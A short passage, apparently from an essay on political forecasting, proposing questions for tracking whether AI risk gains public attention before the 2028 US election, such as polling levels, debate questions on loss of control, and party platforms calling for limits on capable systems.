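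Forecasters could also use other questions to test whether AI risk itself is gaining attention. They could predict whether Gallup's technology category will reach 3% in any month before the November 2028 election, whether a moderator in a general-election debate will ask about loss of control rather than jobs or data centres, and whether either party's 2028 platform will call for binding limits on the most capable systems. Candidates for the nomination will have to start taking positions on such limits in 2027, whatever else is in the news.
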